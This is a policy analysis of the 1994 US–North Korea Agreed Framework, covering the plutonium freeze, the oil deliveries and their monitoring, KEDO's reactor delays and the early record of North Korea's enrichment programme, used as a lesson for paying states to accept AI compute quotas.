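# The 1994 US–North Korea Agreed Framework as a warning about paying states to limit AI compute

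## What was the 1994 agreement, and what has it to do with AI compute?

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, an agreement about North Korea's nuclear programme, in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze, and eventually dismantle, the reactors and reprocessing plant that could supply it with plutonium for nuclear weapons. The United States agreed to arrange for two modern power reactors, and for deliveries of fuel oil until the first reactor was finished, and to move towards normal diplomatic and trade relations. The freeze held for eight years. But the oil deliveries and the reactors fell behind schedule, the US government accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium, and by early 2003 the agreement had collapsed.

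A government that wanted other states to hold back on AI might offer to pay them. The United States and its allies made North Korea a similar offer about plutonium in 1994, and there is a long and fairly detailed record of what followed.

### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear bomb needs a material whose atoms split readily in a chain reaction. In practice, that material is plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a state obtains each in a quite different way.

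Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms in a reactor when some of the uranium in the fuel rods absorbs neutrons. The spent fuel is a mixture of leftover uranium, plutonium and highly radioactive waste, so a chemical plant has to dissolve the rods and separate the plutonium. This is called reprocessing. Reactors and reprocessing plants are large, and a working reactor gives off heat, so plutonium production is hard to hide from satellites.

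Uranium enrichment needs no reactor. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the variant that sustains a chain reaction, and a weapon usually needs about 90 per cent. Enrichment is commonly done with gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin fast enough to push the slightly heavier uranium-238 towards their walls. Each centrifuge enriches the uranium only slightly, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them in a cascade. The halls that house them can be small. Pinkston, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, noted that North Korea could hide any enrichment facility underground.

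In 1994 Washington was worried about how much plutonium North Korea could produce. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a reprocessing plant and a small reactor with an electrical output of 5 megawatts at Yongbyon, 60 miles north of Pyongyang. Both had been operating since the 1980s. Two larger reactors were under construction, one of 50 megawatts at Yongbyon and one of 200 megawatts at Taechon. The small reactor could yield about 7 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the two unfinished ones were expected to add another 200 kilograms a year, enough for about 50 bombs. Roughly 97 per cent of the expected yearly output would therefore have come from reactors that were not yet running.

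All three reactors used graphite as a moderator, the substance that slows neutrons down so that the chain reaction keeps going. Light-water reactors use ordinary water instead. Fuel rods stay longer in a light-water power reactor, so other isotopes (variants of plutonium and of other elements) build up beside the plutonium-239 that weapon designers want. According to the State Department, as GAO reported, this makes the material more dangerous to handle and makes it harder to build bombs with predictable yields. A graphite reactor can run on natural uranium, which North Korea mined itself, whereas light-water reactors need enriched fuel that it would have had to buy abroad.

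A light-water reactor can still be misused. Hassig and Oh reported in the journal *Orbis* that the agreement's opponents worried North Korea could reprocess light-water fuel as well, though they conceded that its technology at the time would have made this difficult.

### The crisis of 1993–1994

In 1985 North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In 1992 it admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that checks such promises. The inspectors soon concluded that North Korea had reprocessed more fuel than it had declared. When the agency demanded access to two undeclared sites, North Korea refused and, on 12 March 1993, announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision hours before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In May 1994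 workers began unloading fuel rods from the small reactor without proper safeguards and mixed them up, which destroyed the evidence of how the reactor had run. The United States prepared sanctions, North Korea replied that it would treat them as an act of war, and American reinforcements arrived in South Korea. In June the former US president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, where the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, offered him a freeze in return for talks. Kim died on 8 July, the day the talks opened, and his son, Kim Jong Il, was in charge when they ended in October.

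### The terms, in the order in which they fell due

GAO judged the Agreed Framework a non-binding political agreement. State Department lawyers chose "decided" for the preamble rather than "agreed", the verb for a binding text, because they wanted room to respond to North Korea's conduct. Neither side could go to court over a broken pledge, so each relied on the order of the steps for protection.

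The IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), the circular that gave the agency's member states the text, sets out most of that sequence. The more detailed steps for the last years come from the December 1995 reactor supply contract, whose terms the US government described in USIA's *KEDO, DPRK Conclude Supply Agreement for LWR Project* (1995).

| When due | United States and partners | North Korea |
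|---|---|---|
| 20 October 1994 | President's letter of assurance | |
| Within one month of signing | | Full freeze, with IAEA monitoring |
| Within three months | First heavy fuel oil; fewer barriers to trade | Fewer barriers to trade |
| Within six months, if possible | Contract to supply the reactors | Once the contract exists, routine inspections resume at sites outside the freeze |
| Each year until the first reactor is finished | Oil, rising to 500,000 tonnes a year | Freeze continues |
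| After a "significant portion" of the reactor project, before key nuclear components | Buildings and non-nuclear equipment in place | Full compliance with IAEA safeguards, including an account of past plutonium |
| When key components for the first reactor begin to arrive | Key nuclear components | Spent fuel leaves the country |
| First reactor complete | Oil ends | Dismantling begins |
| Second reactor complete, target 2003 | Project ends | Dismantling complete |

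The United States moved first, but by the day of signing it had given North Korea only a letter, and North Korea had given up nothing. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, Clinton (1994) told Kim Jong Il that he would use "the full powers of my office" to arrange financing for the reactors and the oil. If others failed to provide them, he would seek to provide them from the United States, subject to the approval of Congress. The promise held only as long as North Korea kept to its side of the agreement.

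A month later the exchange favoured Washington, because North Korea had stopped making plutonium before any oil was due. The freeze covered five facilities: the 5-megawatt reactor, the reprocessing plant, the plant that made fuel rods, and the two building sites. The IAEA monitored them with tamper-indicating seals, video cameras and inspections at 20 minutes' to an hour's notice, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a review of the inspectors' work.

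However, North Korea kept the means of producing plutonium for weapons. About 8,000 spent fuel rods stayed in the country, containing enough plutonium for several weapons, according to a CIA estimate cited in the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. The reprocessing plant also stayed in working order. North Korea told inspectors that the plant's mixer settlers, which are separation machines, needed frequent maintenance so that they would run if the agreement collapsed and it chose to resume its programme. GAO found that the IAEA accepted this and let the operators run the machines briefly each month. This is the clearest example I can think of that a freeze leaves a capability idle but ready for use.

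The text specified only that oil deliveries would start within three months and eventually reach 500,000 tonnes a year. US officials' talking points, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework* (1994), give 50,000 tons in the first three months and 150,000 in the first year. The Congressional Research Service (2001), which advises Congress, gives a slower schedule, with 50,000 tons in 1995 and the full amount from 1996. Officially, the oil made up for electricity that North Korea would lose from its small reactor and from the two it was abandoning half-built. But GAO noted that the existing facilities were reportedly not connected to a power grid. The new capacity was also far larger than the capacity it replaced, at about 2,000 megawatts compared with 255 under the old plan.

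From this point, the two sides were trading each year of oil for a year without new plutonium. Either could stop at short notice and lose little, which limited how badly one could cheat the other but also made it easy to leave the agreement.

The reactors were a much bigger commitment. On 9 March 1995 the United States, Japan and South Korea founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to build them and to supply the oil. The reactors were formally a loan, and North Korea would repay the cost of each one without interest over the 20 years after it was completed, including a three-year grace period. GAO expected the reactors to cost more than $4 billion, with most of the money coming from South Korea and Japan. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* put the cost at $5–6 billion. It also estimated the American share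 of the oil and of KEDO's overheads at about $30 million a year, which Congress had to approve. Nobody had agreed to pay for a power grid able to carry the new electricity, which would cost perhaps another $750 million.

The hardest exchange was due midway through the project. North Korea had declared about 90 grams of plutonium to the IAEA. American intelligence agencies believed it had separated about 12 kilograms, enough for one or two bombs, and foreign estimates ranged from 7 to 24 kilograms. The agreement postponed this question until a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete, which the Congressional Research Service estimated was at least five years away. North Korea would then have to give inspectors access to its records and sites before it received any key nuclear components. Both sides would have had much to lose at that point, because KEDO would have spent most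 of its money and North Korea would have had only two expensive shells that could not produce electricity. The inspectors needed three to four years for their work, according to the Arms Control Association, so the reactors would be delayed if North Korea waited until the last permitted moment to let them begin.

The steps became hard to undo only after that. The spent fuel would leave the country as the components arrived, and North Korea would dismantle the old plants as the new ones started up. American officials said in their talking points that the agreement "terminates the existing DPRK nuclear program" (DPRK is North Korea's official abbreviation), but it would not have done so until 2003, even if everything had gone to schedule, and until then it paused the programme.

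### Where the agreement ruled out enrichment

The freeze applied to "graphite-moderated reactors and related facilities", which covered the plutonium route to a bomb. The list of frozen sites included no centrifuge plant for enriching uranium. The Agreed Framework addressed enrichment indirectly, through North Korea's earlier denuclearisation declaration with South Korea. In the third part of the Framework, on peace and security, North Korea promised to "consistently take steps to implement" that declaration, which the two countries had concluded nearly three years before.

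In the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Declaration on The Denuclearization of The Korean Peninsula*, dated 20 January 1992, the two Koreas state that they "shall not possess nuclear reprocessing and uranium enrichment facilities". But each side could inspect only places that it had chosen and the other had agreed to, under procedures that a joint commission still had to work out. The two Koreas never settled those procedures, and NTI's *US-DPRK Agreed Framework* describes the declaration as stalled since 1993.

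The Agreed Framework treated the two routes to a bomb very differently. Inspectors lived beside the plutonium plants, and North Korea had promised to stop work there by a fixed date. On enrichment, it had promised only to take steps towards carrying out an older pledge, with no date and no working inspections. It was already breaking that pledge by owning a reprocessing plant. The NPT added some protection, because North Korea's safeguards agreement required it to declare all its nuclear material, but the negotiators had postponed full compliance with that agreement.

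When the United States later accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, its officials relied on this clause. According to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, they argued that enrichment broke both the spirit and the letter of the 1994 accord. Their case on the letter was fair, and I think strong in substance, because the declaration flatly bans enrichment facilities.

 The weakness was practical: a ban stood in one document, and the inspectors worked from another.

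### From plutonium to compute

Compute is the computing capacity, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that companies and governments use to train and run AI systems. Training a system means adjusting its internal numbers by passing huge amounts of data through it, and running it means using the finished system. More chips generally allow a more capable system, or more copies of it at once. A compute quota would be an agreed limit on the AI compute that a state may hold or use. Negotiators could express it as a number of chips of a given quality, as calculations per second, or as the electrical power that the data centres draw.

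The oil and the reactors were side payments, which are money, goods or access that others give a state for accepting a limit it would otherwise refuse. For a compute quota, the payment might be cash, electricity, or access to AI systems that run in another country.

An agreement to pay a state for limiting a capability needs a baseline, which is the level of capability at a stated date against which the parties measure the state's restraint and calculate its payment. The 1994 baseline was generous to North Korea because the compensation covered two reactors it had not finished. Such an agreement also has to account for latency, which is the technical ability to build a weapon, or another feared capability, without having built it. An idle reprocessing plant beside a pond full of spent fuel is an example of latency.

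Under the Agreed Framework, outsiders paid North Korea to freeze a dangerous capability, but it kept the equipment and skill to start again. Under a paid compute quota, outsiders would similarly pay a state to keep its AI compute below a limit, and the state would keep its engineers, its power stations and whatever chips the quota allowed. In both cases, the buyer must keep paying for as long as it wants the restraint to last, and needs some way to verify it. However, chips differ from reactors in ways that affect all of these points, and proposals for AI agreements differ from the 1994 deal.

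The North Korean case raises two fears. One is that payment would encourage hidden capacity, meaning capability that a state has not declared or that inspectors cannot see. A state that conceals a second programme can collect the payment and keep the capability. But a state under an unpaid limit also has reasons to cheat, so the question is whether payment makes concealment more likely or whether the risk of losing it deters the state.

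The other fear is that paying states encourages them to build up a threat so that they can be paid to stop. A country with no reactors would have had no freeze to sell in 1994. Hassig and Oh found that the Agreed Framework was unpopular in Congress because many believed it rewarded North Korea for breaking its earlier commitments to the IAEA. Whether that belief supports a general objection to such payments depends on whether North Korea built its reactors intending to sell a freeze, and on whether other governments, having seen it paid, would build up something of their own to sell.

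## Did each side deliver what it had promised?

North Korea kept its central promise. It shut its plutonium plants about a month after signing the Agreed Framework and left them shut for eight years, although it would not let inspectors find out how much plutonium it had made before then. The United States and its partners shipped the oil they had promised, often months late, but had only just begun pouring concrete for the first reactor when the agreement broke down.

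### The freeze

IAEA inspectors visited the frozen sites between 23 and 28 November 1994. They found the three working plants shut down and construction stopped at the two larger reactors. From then on the agency kept at least two inspectors in the country at all times, because it thought a smaller presence would not be credible. At the unfinished reactors, inspectors took a first set of photographs, then returned a few times a year to take more and compare them for signs of new building. GAO reported that by 1998 the IAEA was confident that operations and construction had ceased. The monitoring was also cheap, at about $5 million in 1995 and $6.7 million in 1996.

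In March 1996 North Korea let inspections resume at smaller sites outside the freeze. These included a research reactor, a store of fuel rods and about 30 places with small quantities of nuclear material. Inspectors could measure the material there, but they could not wipe surfaces to test for radioactive particles, a routine check at similar sites elsewhere.

The small reactor's 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained about 25 kilograms of plutonium, had been in a pond since the middle of 1994. They needed attention quickly because their magnesium-alloy casing corrodes in water. Operators of such reactors normally reprocess the fuel fairly soon for this reason, but the agreement forbade reprocessing. The US Department of Energy therefore agreed to seal the rods in gas-filled canisters, which would slow the corrosion and make the fuel easier to guard.

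The US Department of Energy expected to clean the pond and pack the spent fuel rods for $10.2 million. But North Korea's water treatment system had failed on its first day, and the water was murky with algae. The American team then waited eight months for US funding approvals and permission to enter North Korea, while the sludge in the pond grew from about one inch deep to as much as six. The team brought in more than 200 tons of equipment and supplies through Beijing because it could buy almost nothing locally. Work also stopped for two months after a North Korean submarine entered South Korean waters. By April 1997 the department had received $25.8 million for the job, according to GAO, and had packed three-quarters of the rods. By the end of January 1998 it had packed about 95 per cent.

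North Korea cooperated with all this, but it resisted almost every check that could have revealed its past nuclear activity. It would not let the IAEA measure the plutonium in the rods as the Americans packed them. It also refused to allow instruments on the tanks of liquid waste at the reprocessing plant. The composition of that waste held evidence of earlier reprocessing, and the inspectors could not protect this evidence with seals and cameras alone, because the tanks were connected to pipes that they could not reach. North Korea would consider visits to some technical buildings only case by case, and it never adequately accounted for the parts it had made for the two unfinished reactors.

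Some of this evidence would not last. Inspectors could measure the plutonium in the rods at any time, but to reconstruct how the reactor had run, they also needed to measure short-lived fission products (radioactive fragments of split atoms) before they decayed. From 1995 the IAEA warned repeatedly that the chance to verify North Korea's declaration "might be lost".

North Korea replied that these were questions about its history, which the agreement had postponed. GAO found this position consistent with the agreed timetable. American officials argued that the promise of "full cooperation" with the monitoring included preserving evidence, but conceded that this was only implicit. A legal disagreement underlay the dispute. The IAEA held that its 1992 safeguards agreement with North Korea was still in force, but North Korea believed it owed inspectors at the frozen sites only what it had promised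 in 1994.

The agreement's wording favored North Korea on when it had to open its records. North Korea's case was weaker on the waste tanks, because they belonged to a frozen plant and the IAEA could not tell whether anyone was removing or altering the waste.

### What the freeze prevented

The value of the freeze depends on how much plutonium the reactors would have made and how much a bomb needs. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Niksch, 2002), a Congressional Research Service brief, gives the same yearly plutonium yields as GAO but a different number of bombs. It cites Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, who thought the 200 kilograms from the two larger reactors would make nearly 30 bombs a year. GAO estimated about 50.

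The two counts differ because they assume different amounts of plutonium per bomb. Thirty bombs from 200 kilograms means nearly 7 kilograms each, close to the IAEA's standard figure of 8. An IAEA spokesman admitted in 1994 that officials had long known this standard was too high, and said the agency kept it because member governments wanted it. In January of that year, the US Department of Energy had halved its average for a small bomb from 8 kilograms to 4, which gives 50 bombs. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, calculated that a state with "low technology" could use 3 kilograms to get a one-kiloton explosion, which is small for a nuclear weapon but enough to kill tens of thousands of people.

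| Source of plutonium | Amount | Bombs at 8 kg each | Bombs at 4 kg each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent fuel in the pond | 25 kg | 3 | 6 |
| Small reactor, eight years at 7 kg a year | 56 kg | 7 | 14 |
| Two larger reactors, each full year of operation | 200 kg | 25 | 50 |

The figures in the first two rows are fairly reliable. Together they come to about 80 kilograms of plutonium, enough for 10 to 20 bombs, if the small reactor had run steadily. It might not have, since it shut down for about 70 days in 1989 and slowed in 1990 and 1991. The freeze only delayed the extraction of plutonium from the rods in the pond, because they were still in North Korea when the agreement ended.

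The last row is much less certain, because neither reactor was finished. In January 1995 the US Secretary of Defense, William Perry, told Congress that the 50-megawatt reactor had been due for completion that year. He expected the 200-megawatt reactor to follow in 1996. On that timetable, both could have run for six full years by the end of 2002 and made 1,200 kilograms of plutonium, enough for 150 to 300 bombs.

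North Korea told the IAEA that it had made only about half the graphite blocks the 50-megawatt reactor needed to run, and none for the other reactor. Either Washington had overestimated how close the reactors were to completion, or North Korea was hiding blocks. North Korea said it had stopped making parts in July 1993, after it began discussing replacement reactors with the United States. The IAEA could not rule out that more parts existed.

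If the reactors had started up in 2000, they would have made at most 600 kilograms of plutonium by the end of 2002. Even that figure assumes North Korea could have finished building them despite a severe famine in the mid-1990s and a shortage of energy. *U.S. Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Jun, 2003), another Congressional Research Service study, cites estimates that the country's energy supplies had fallen by more than half since 1990. A cautious estimate is therefore that the freeze kept North Korea from obtaining about ten bombs' worth of plutonium while it lasted. The true figure could be over a hundred, but only if the American timetable was roughly right.

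The freeze did not affect plutonium that North Korea had already separated. According to Niksch, the US National Intelligence Council judged in December 2001 that North Korea had produced one or possibly two nuclear weapons.

### The oil

By 31 July 1999 North Korea had received 1.9 million tonnes of heavy fuel oil, at a cost of about $222 million. Each year's oil was due by 20 October. GAO obtained the delivery figures from KEDO:

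| Delivery year | Tonnes delivered | Cost | Last delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 150,393 | $15.8 million | October 1995 |
| 1996 | 500,000 | $67.4 million | October 1996 |
| 1997 | 500,327 | $65.0 million | January 1998 |
| 1998 | 499,910 | $48.7 million | February 1999 |
| 1999, to July | 246,777 | $25.5 million | Year still in progress |

North Korea got nearly all the oil due for the first four years, but the last of the 1997 oil arrived three months late and the last of the 1998 oil four months late. Deliveries were also very uneven within each year. No oil came in some months, while in October 1996 KEDO delivered 103,500 tonnes, over a fifth of the annual amount, just in time for the deadline.

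KEDO had trouble delivering the oil because it was short of cash. It owed North Korea a fixed number of tonnes, but its funding depended on what governments chose to give each year. According to KEDO figures cited in Manyin and Jun, governments contributed about $41.6 million for oil in 1996, while the oil for that delivery year cost $67.4 million. The accounting periods do not match exactly, but there was clearly a shortfall, which KEDO covered with credit. By May 1997 it owed $27 million to oil suppliers and another $19 million in loans secured by a Japanese fund. It had delivered only 85,000 of the 500,000 tonnes due that October.

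The irregular deliveries added costs. North Korean ports had little storage and could not unload large cargoes quickly, so by mid-1999 KEDO had paid about $3 million for tankers kept waiting, along with $4 million in interest. North Korea asked for a schedule with firm dates. In February 1999, KEDO gave it a provisional schedule for the first time, but warned that the timing depended on funding from national legislatures.

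Falling oil prices at first helped KEDO to pay off debt and ship more regularly. The cost of a tonne, including freight, fell from $136 in October 1996 to less than $86 in February 1999, but was back up to $123 by August 1999. GAO told Congress that the United States had to find another $18.1 million that September so that KEDO could finish the year's deliveries and begin the next year's. At 500,000 tonnes a year, each $10 increase in the price of a tonne added $5 million to the annual cost.

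In January 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress to expect an American contribution of $20–30 million a year. The United States paid KEDO $22 million in 1996 and $25 million in 1997, both within that range. It then paid $50 million in 1998, about $65 million in each of the next two years, $75 million in 2001 and $90.5 million in 2002. Niksch puts the total cost of the oil in 2001 at over $100 million, while KEDO's accounts show about $90 million in contributions for oil that year.

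Christopher's forecast could have held only if other governments had paid for more than half of the oil. The United States repeatedly asked countries in South-East Asia and the Persian Gulf to contribute, with little success. South Korea and Japan put their money into the reactors instead. The European Union joined KEDO's executive board in 1997 and gave about $15 million a year or a little more. Most of that went on oil until 2001, but in 2002 all of it went to the reactors. The American share of the oil money rose from 53 per cent in 1996 to 98 per cent in 2002, while the total oil bill also grew.

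Congress made the money harder to obtain. Republicans, who largely opposed the Agreed Framework, won control of both houses in November 1994, weeks after the signing. Aoki (2017), in *KEDO*, a University of Maryland study of the consortium, writes that raising money at home then became particularly difficult. From 1998, Congress required the president to certify progress in nuclear and missile talks with North Korea before he could spend money on KEDO. Congress still paid, and its contribution in 2002 was three times the top of Christopher's range. Its resistance made the funding uncertain from year to year but did not keep it small.

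North Korea complained about the late shipments, though it is disputed how much the delays contributed to the agreement's collapse. The oil was useful to North Korea. One of KEDO's consultants estimated that 500,000 tonnes was 45 per cent of the heavy fuel oil the country needed in 1996. Researchers at the Nautilus Institute, cited by Manyin and Jun, estimated that the shipments fuelled about 8 per cent of its electricity over the year, and probably much more in winter, when its hydroelectric plants produce less. The shipments made up only about 2.5 per cent of its total energy supply.

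### Where the oil went

Under the agreement, North Korea could use the oil only for heating and electricity. In February 1995 American officials disclosed that North Korea had diverted a small amount of the first shipment to industry, and Gallucci hinted that the oil had gone into steelmaking. KEDO began installing a monitoring system in the middle of that year.

The size of the shipments made monitoring harder. Officials had based the 500,000 tonnes on what one power station, Sonbong in the far north-east, would burn at full capacity, but Sonbong ran at about 40 per cent. The United States and North Korea therefore approved six more plants to burn the rest, and KEDO had to put flow meters on the oil pipes at all seven.

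North Korean staff faxed the meter readings to KEDO every two weeks. KEDO and its contractor, the engineering firm Fluor Daniel, visited two or three times a year on dates agreed in advance. At first the meters did not store past readings and the printouts carried no time or date, so KEDO could not be sure which period the printouts covered. In March 1997 KEDO began adding recorders that stored daily readings.

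North Korea's unstable electricity supply repeatedly disabled the oil meters. In 1998 the meters worked all year at Pukchang and 96 per cent of the time at Sonbong, and these two plants burned 71 per cent of the oil. However, the meters at the Pyongyang plant, which burned 16 per cent, were down for almost half the year, and those at Chongjin, which burned 5 per cent, never worked. If the Pyongyang and Chongjin plants burned oil at a steady rate, they burned about an eighth of that year's oil without a working meter.

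Nobody monitored the oil between the tanker and the power station. It travelled by rail and pipeline and was stored in tanks and open pits, where North Korea could mix it with oil from other suppliers. State Department officials considered monitoring the storage sites but decided it was impractical, because KEDO's oil would have needed separate tanks. GAO calculated that about 110,000 tonnes, 22 per cent of a year's supply, should have been in storage at the end of June 1999. It subtracted the consumption that North Korea reported from the amount delivered, so any oil that North Korea had sold without reporting it would have been counted as stored.

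The most suspicious episode was at Sonbong, which had burned more than half of all the oil. Its meters failed on 18 January 1999, and KEDO did not repair them until 26 April. In the six months before the failure, North Korea had reported burning about 10,700 tonnes every two weeks. The reported average rose to over 17,300 tonnes during the outage and fell back to 11,500 after the repair. According to a Fluor Daniel representative, burning that much during the outage would have required all three boilers to run continuously near their record levels, whereas the plant normally ran one or two at a time. Over the 14 weeks, the reported excess was about 46,000 tonnes, or 9 per cent of a year's shipments.

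North Korean officials said that a winter shortage of hydropower had forced the plant to burn more oil, and that some oil had leaked from an open pit, which would distort figures calculated from the stock level. KEDO could confirm neither explanation, and the previous three winters had shown no similar jump. Overstating consumption could have hidden oil that had gone elsewhere, but neither KEDO nor Fluor Daniel found signs of meter tampering.

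The State Department acknowledged some evidence that North Korea had misused perhaps 5 per cent of the oil, or 75,000 tonnes out of 1.5 million, but saw no clear evidence of significant diversion. It also relied on "national technical means", meaning satellites and other intelligence methods. KEDO's deliveries had passed 1.5 million tonnes by the end of February 1999, so the estimate probably leaves out much of the unexplained oil at Sonbong. Even if North Korea diverted all the unexplained oil too, the total would be about 120,000 tonnes, or 6 per cent of the oil delivered by July 1999.

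Heavy fuel oil was also a sensible form of payment, because diverting it would do much less harm than diverting cash. State Department officials said it had little use beyond heating and power, and that refining it yielded so little petrol or diesel that there was hardly any incentive to try. It can still fuel ships and steel plants, and burning it in power stations may free other fuel for the army.

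### The reactors

The payers did much worse at delivering the reactors, which were worth far more to North Korea than the oil. KEDO estimated that the reactors would cost $4.6 billion. In November 1998, four years after the Agreed Framework was signed, its members agreed that South Korea would pay $3.22 billion, Japan $1 billion and the European Union $76 million. That left about $300 million that nobody had promised to pay.

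The first delay came from a dispute over whose reactors to build. South Korea was going to pay for most of the project and wanted to supply its own design. North Korea wanted American reactors and at first refused to deal with South Korea or KEDO. In June 1995, at talks in Kuala Lumpur, it agreed to negotiate with KEDO. It later accepted the South Korean reactors but insisted on calling them "American" because the technology had originally come from the United States, while South Korea wanted to call them "Korean". According to Aoki, the compromise was to use a technical description of the reactor type instead of a nationality.

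North Korea and KEDO signed the supply contract on 15 December 1995, almost eight months after the target date. They then had to negotiate eight more protocols. None of KEDO's three founding members had diplomatic relations with North Korea, so even ordinary arrangements needed a special agreement. KEDO's staff, for example, had to use their KEDO identity cards as passports.

Work began in August 1997 at Kumho, a rural site on the north-east coast where the Soviet Union had once promised to build reactors. The site lacked basic infrastructure, so KEDO built a port, roads, housing and a medical facility. Its workers also removed four million cubic metres of rock and soil from a mountain to make the foundations. KEDO later moved its estimated completion date from 2003 to 2007.

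Some of the later delays came from disputes among the countries funding the project. Japanese officials held up work because an environmental report called the waters off the site the "East Sea", the Korean name, instead of the "Sea of Japan". KEDO compromised by using only "Sea". Japan also hesitated to approve more construction money when an American industry body wanted the project to follow US standards for concrete anchors. Japan feared this would set a precedent for its own building rules.

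North Korea caused delays too. In 2001 it withdrew its workers and demanded higher pay. KEDO replaced them mostly with ethnic Koreans from Uzbekistan, which had joined the consortium the year before. This cost more than the pay rise would have, but some KEDO members thought it important not to give in to a demand they considered unreasonable.

KEDO held a ceremony for the pouring of the first concrete in August 2002, nearly eight years after the signing. By then, according to Niksch, most estimates put the reactors' completion well beyond 2010. North Korea had already demanded in March 2000 that the United States compensate it for the electricity it would lack because the reactors would not be ready by 2003.

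The payers had not clearly broken their word, because 2003 was only a target. The chief American negotiator told GAO's auditors that the United States had deliberately avoided a fixed schedule. This protected Washington from a charge of breach, but it left North Korea unsure when, or whether, the main payment would arrive. Each delay in construction also pushed back the inspectors' verification of North Korea's past plutonium production, which American officials had first expected to begin in about 1999.

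Three other problems could have stopped the reactors from running even if construction had gone smoothly:

- **The grid.** North Korea's electricity network could not have handled the output of even one reactor. It also lacked an outside power supply for the site, which a nuclear plant needs to run its cooling pumps when the reactor shuts down. Nobody had agreed to pay for an upgrade, and the $750 million estimate was only a rough one by the Department of Energy. An American engineering company told GAO that two lines might cost about $315 million, without substations, while Aoki puts the full upgrade at over a billion.
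- **Liability.** Nobody had established whether North Korea could pay for the damage if there was an accident. This particularly worried the companies that were going to supply components.
- **American permission.** Major components relied on US technology. Washington therefore needed a nuclear cooperation agreement with North Korea before they could be supplied, and the two governments had not negotiated one.

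The reactors could not have been running in 2003, whatever happened between Washington and Pyongyang in 2002. According to its own history, KEDO suspended construction in December 2003, withdrew the last workers in January 2006 and terminated the project on 31 May that year.

### What each side had delivered, and at what cost

The two governments only partly kept their political promises. On 20 January 1995, a day before the deadline, the Clinton administration allowed telephone links, the use of American credit cards in North Korea and imports of magnesite, a mineral used in steelmaking. It did not order an end to most economic sanctions until June 2000, as part of a later bargain over missile tests. By April 1995, the two governments had settled most technical arrangements for liaison offices, the lowest level of diplomatic representation, but North Korea then became reluctant to complete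 the rest.

| Promise | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **North Korea** | | |
| Freeze five plutonium facilities | 21 November 1994 | In place when inspectors arrived on 23 November; lasted until December 2002 |
| Inspections outside the freeze | After the supply contract | Resumed March 1996, with no surface samples |
| Safe storage of spent fuel | During reactor construction | About 95 per cent packed by January 1998, at American expense |
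| Account of past plutonium | Before key reactor components arrived | Not given; the project never reached that stage |
| Removal of fuel, dismantling of plants | As the new reactors were equipped and completed | Never fell due |
| **United States and partners** | | |
| First 150,000 tonnes of oil | October 1995 | On time |
| 500,000 tonnes of oil a year | Every October from 1996 | On time in 1996; three months late for 1997, four for 1998; suspended from December 2002 |
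| Fewer barriers to trade | 21 January 1995 | Small steps on time; most sanctions ended from June 2000 |
| Liaison offices | No fixed date | Not opened |
| Reactor supply contract | April 1995, if possible | December 1995 |
| Two light-water reactors | Target of 2003 | First concrete August 2002; cancelled May 2006 |

The United States paid KEDO $401.4 million between 1995 and 2002, or about $50 million for each of the eight years of the freeze. Work on the spent fuel adds roughly $50 million in total, if the Department of Energy spent the $5 million a year it expected to need after 1997. This brings the American cost to about $56 million a year, around twice what Christopher had forecast.

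That figure leaves out food aid worth $615 million, which the Clinton administration described as humanitarian and separate from security matters. Manyin and Jun note that the administration still used food aid to bring North Korea to several security negotiations. Counting all the food aid as payment would more than double the American cost, to about $133 million a year.

KEDO's other members together spent more than the United States did, mainly on the reactors. Manyin and Jun put the American share of KEDO's funding at about a quarter, which implies that the members had paid roughly $1.6 billion in total by the end of 2002, or $200 million for each year of the freeze.

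## What was the secret enrichment programme, and how much was known?

While inspectors watched the plutonium plants at Yongbyon, North Korea was collecting what it needed to enrich uranium elsewhere. By 2002 it had about two dozen sample centrifuges from Pakistan, training to use them, and very probably its own supply of the gas that centrifuges process. It was also trying to buy materials for thousands more. Nobody has shown that it had a working enrichment plant by then.

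### The record, date by date

North Korea had considered enrichment before, but in 1992 it reportedly told Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, that the technology was beyond its abilities. Much of the expertise it lacked came from Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's main enrichment laboratory and a smuggling network that sold the laboratory's centrifuge designs abroad. The two main designs were the P-1 and the more productive P-2. Both use uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a uranium compound that turns to gas when gently heated.

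The fullest chronology of the enrichment programme is in the *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2011), by the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea for the Security Council. The UN never officially published the report because governments on the sanctions committee disagreed, according to the National Committee on North Korea's *UN Panel of Experts DPRK 2011 Report*. The best accounts of what Washington believed in 2002 are Pollack's *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework* (2003) and Harrison's *Did North Korea Cheat?* (2005). Pollack and Harrison both criticised how the US government used its intelligence.

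| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 or 1994 | North Korean technicians train on centrifuges at Khan's laboratory | Disputed: the date rests on Khan's word, and the press has attributed conflicting statements to him |
| Late 1990s | North Korea starts a secret enrichment programme | Estimated: US intelligence, cited by Pollack |
| End of the 1990s | Experimental work on making UF6 | Estimated: UN Panel of Experts |
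| 1999 | North Korea tries to buy two frequency converters, which control a centrifuge's speed, from a Japanese firm | Attempt documented: US Department of Energy, cited by Harrison |
| About 2000 | About two dozen P-1 and P-2 centrifuges arrive from Pakistan | Documented: Pakistan's former president, Pervez Musharraf, confirmed it. The exact date is estimated |
| February 2001 | Libya receives a large cylinder of UF6 that had been in North Korea | Shipment documented; North Korean origin of the uranium estimated |
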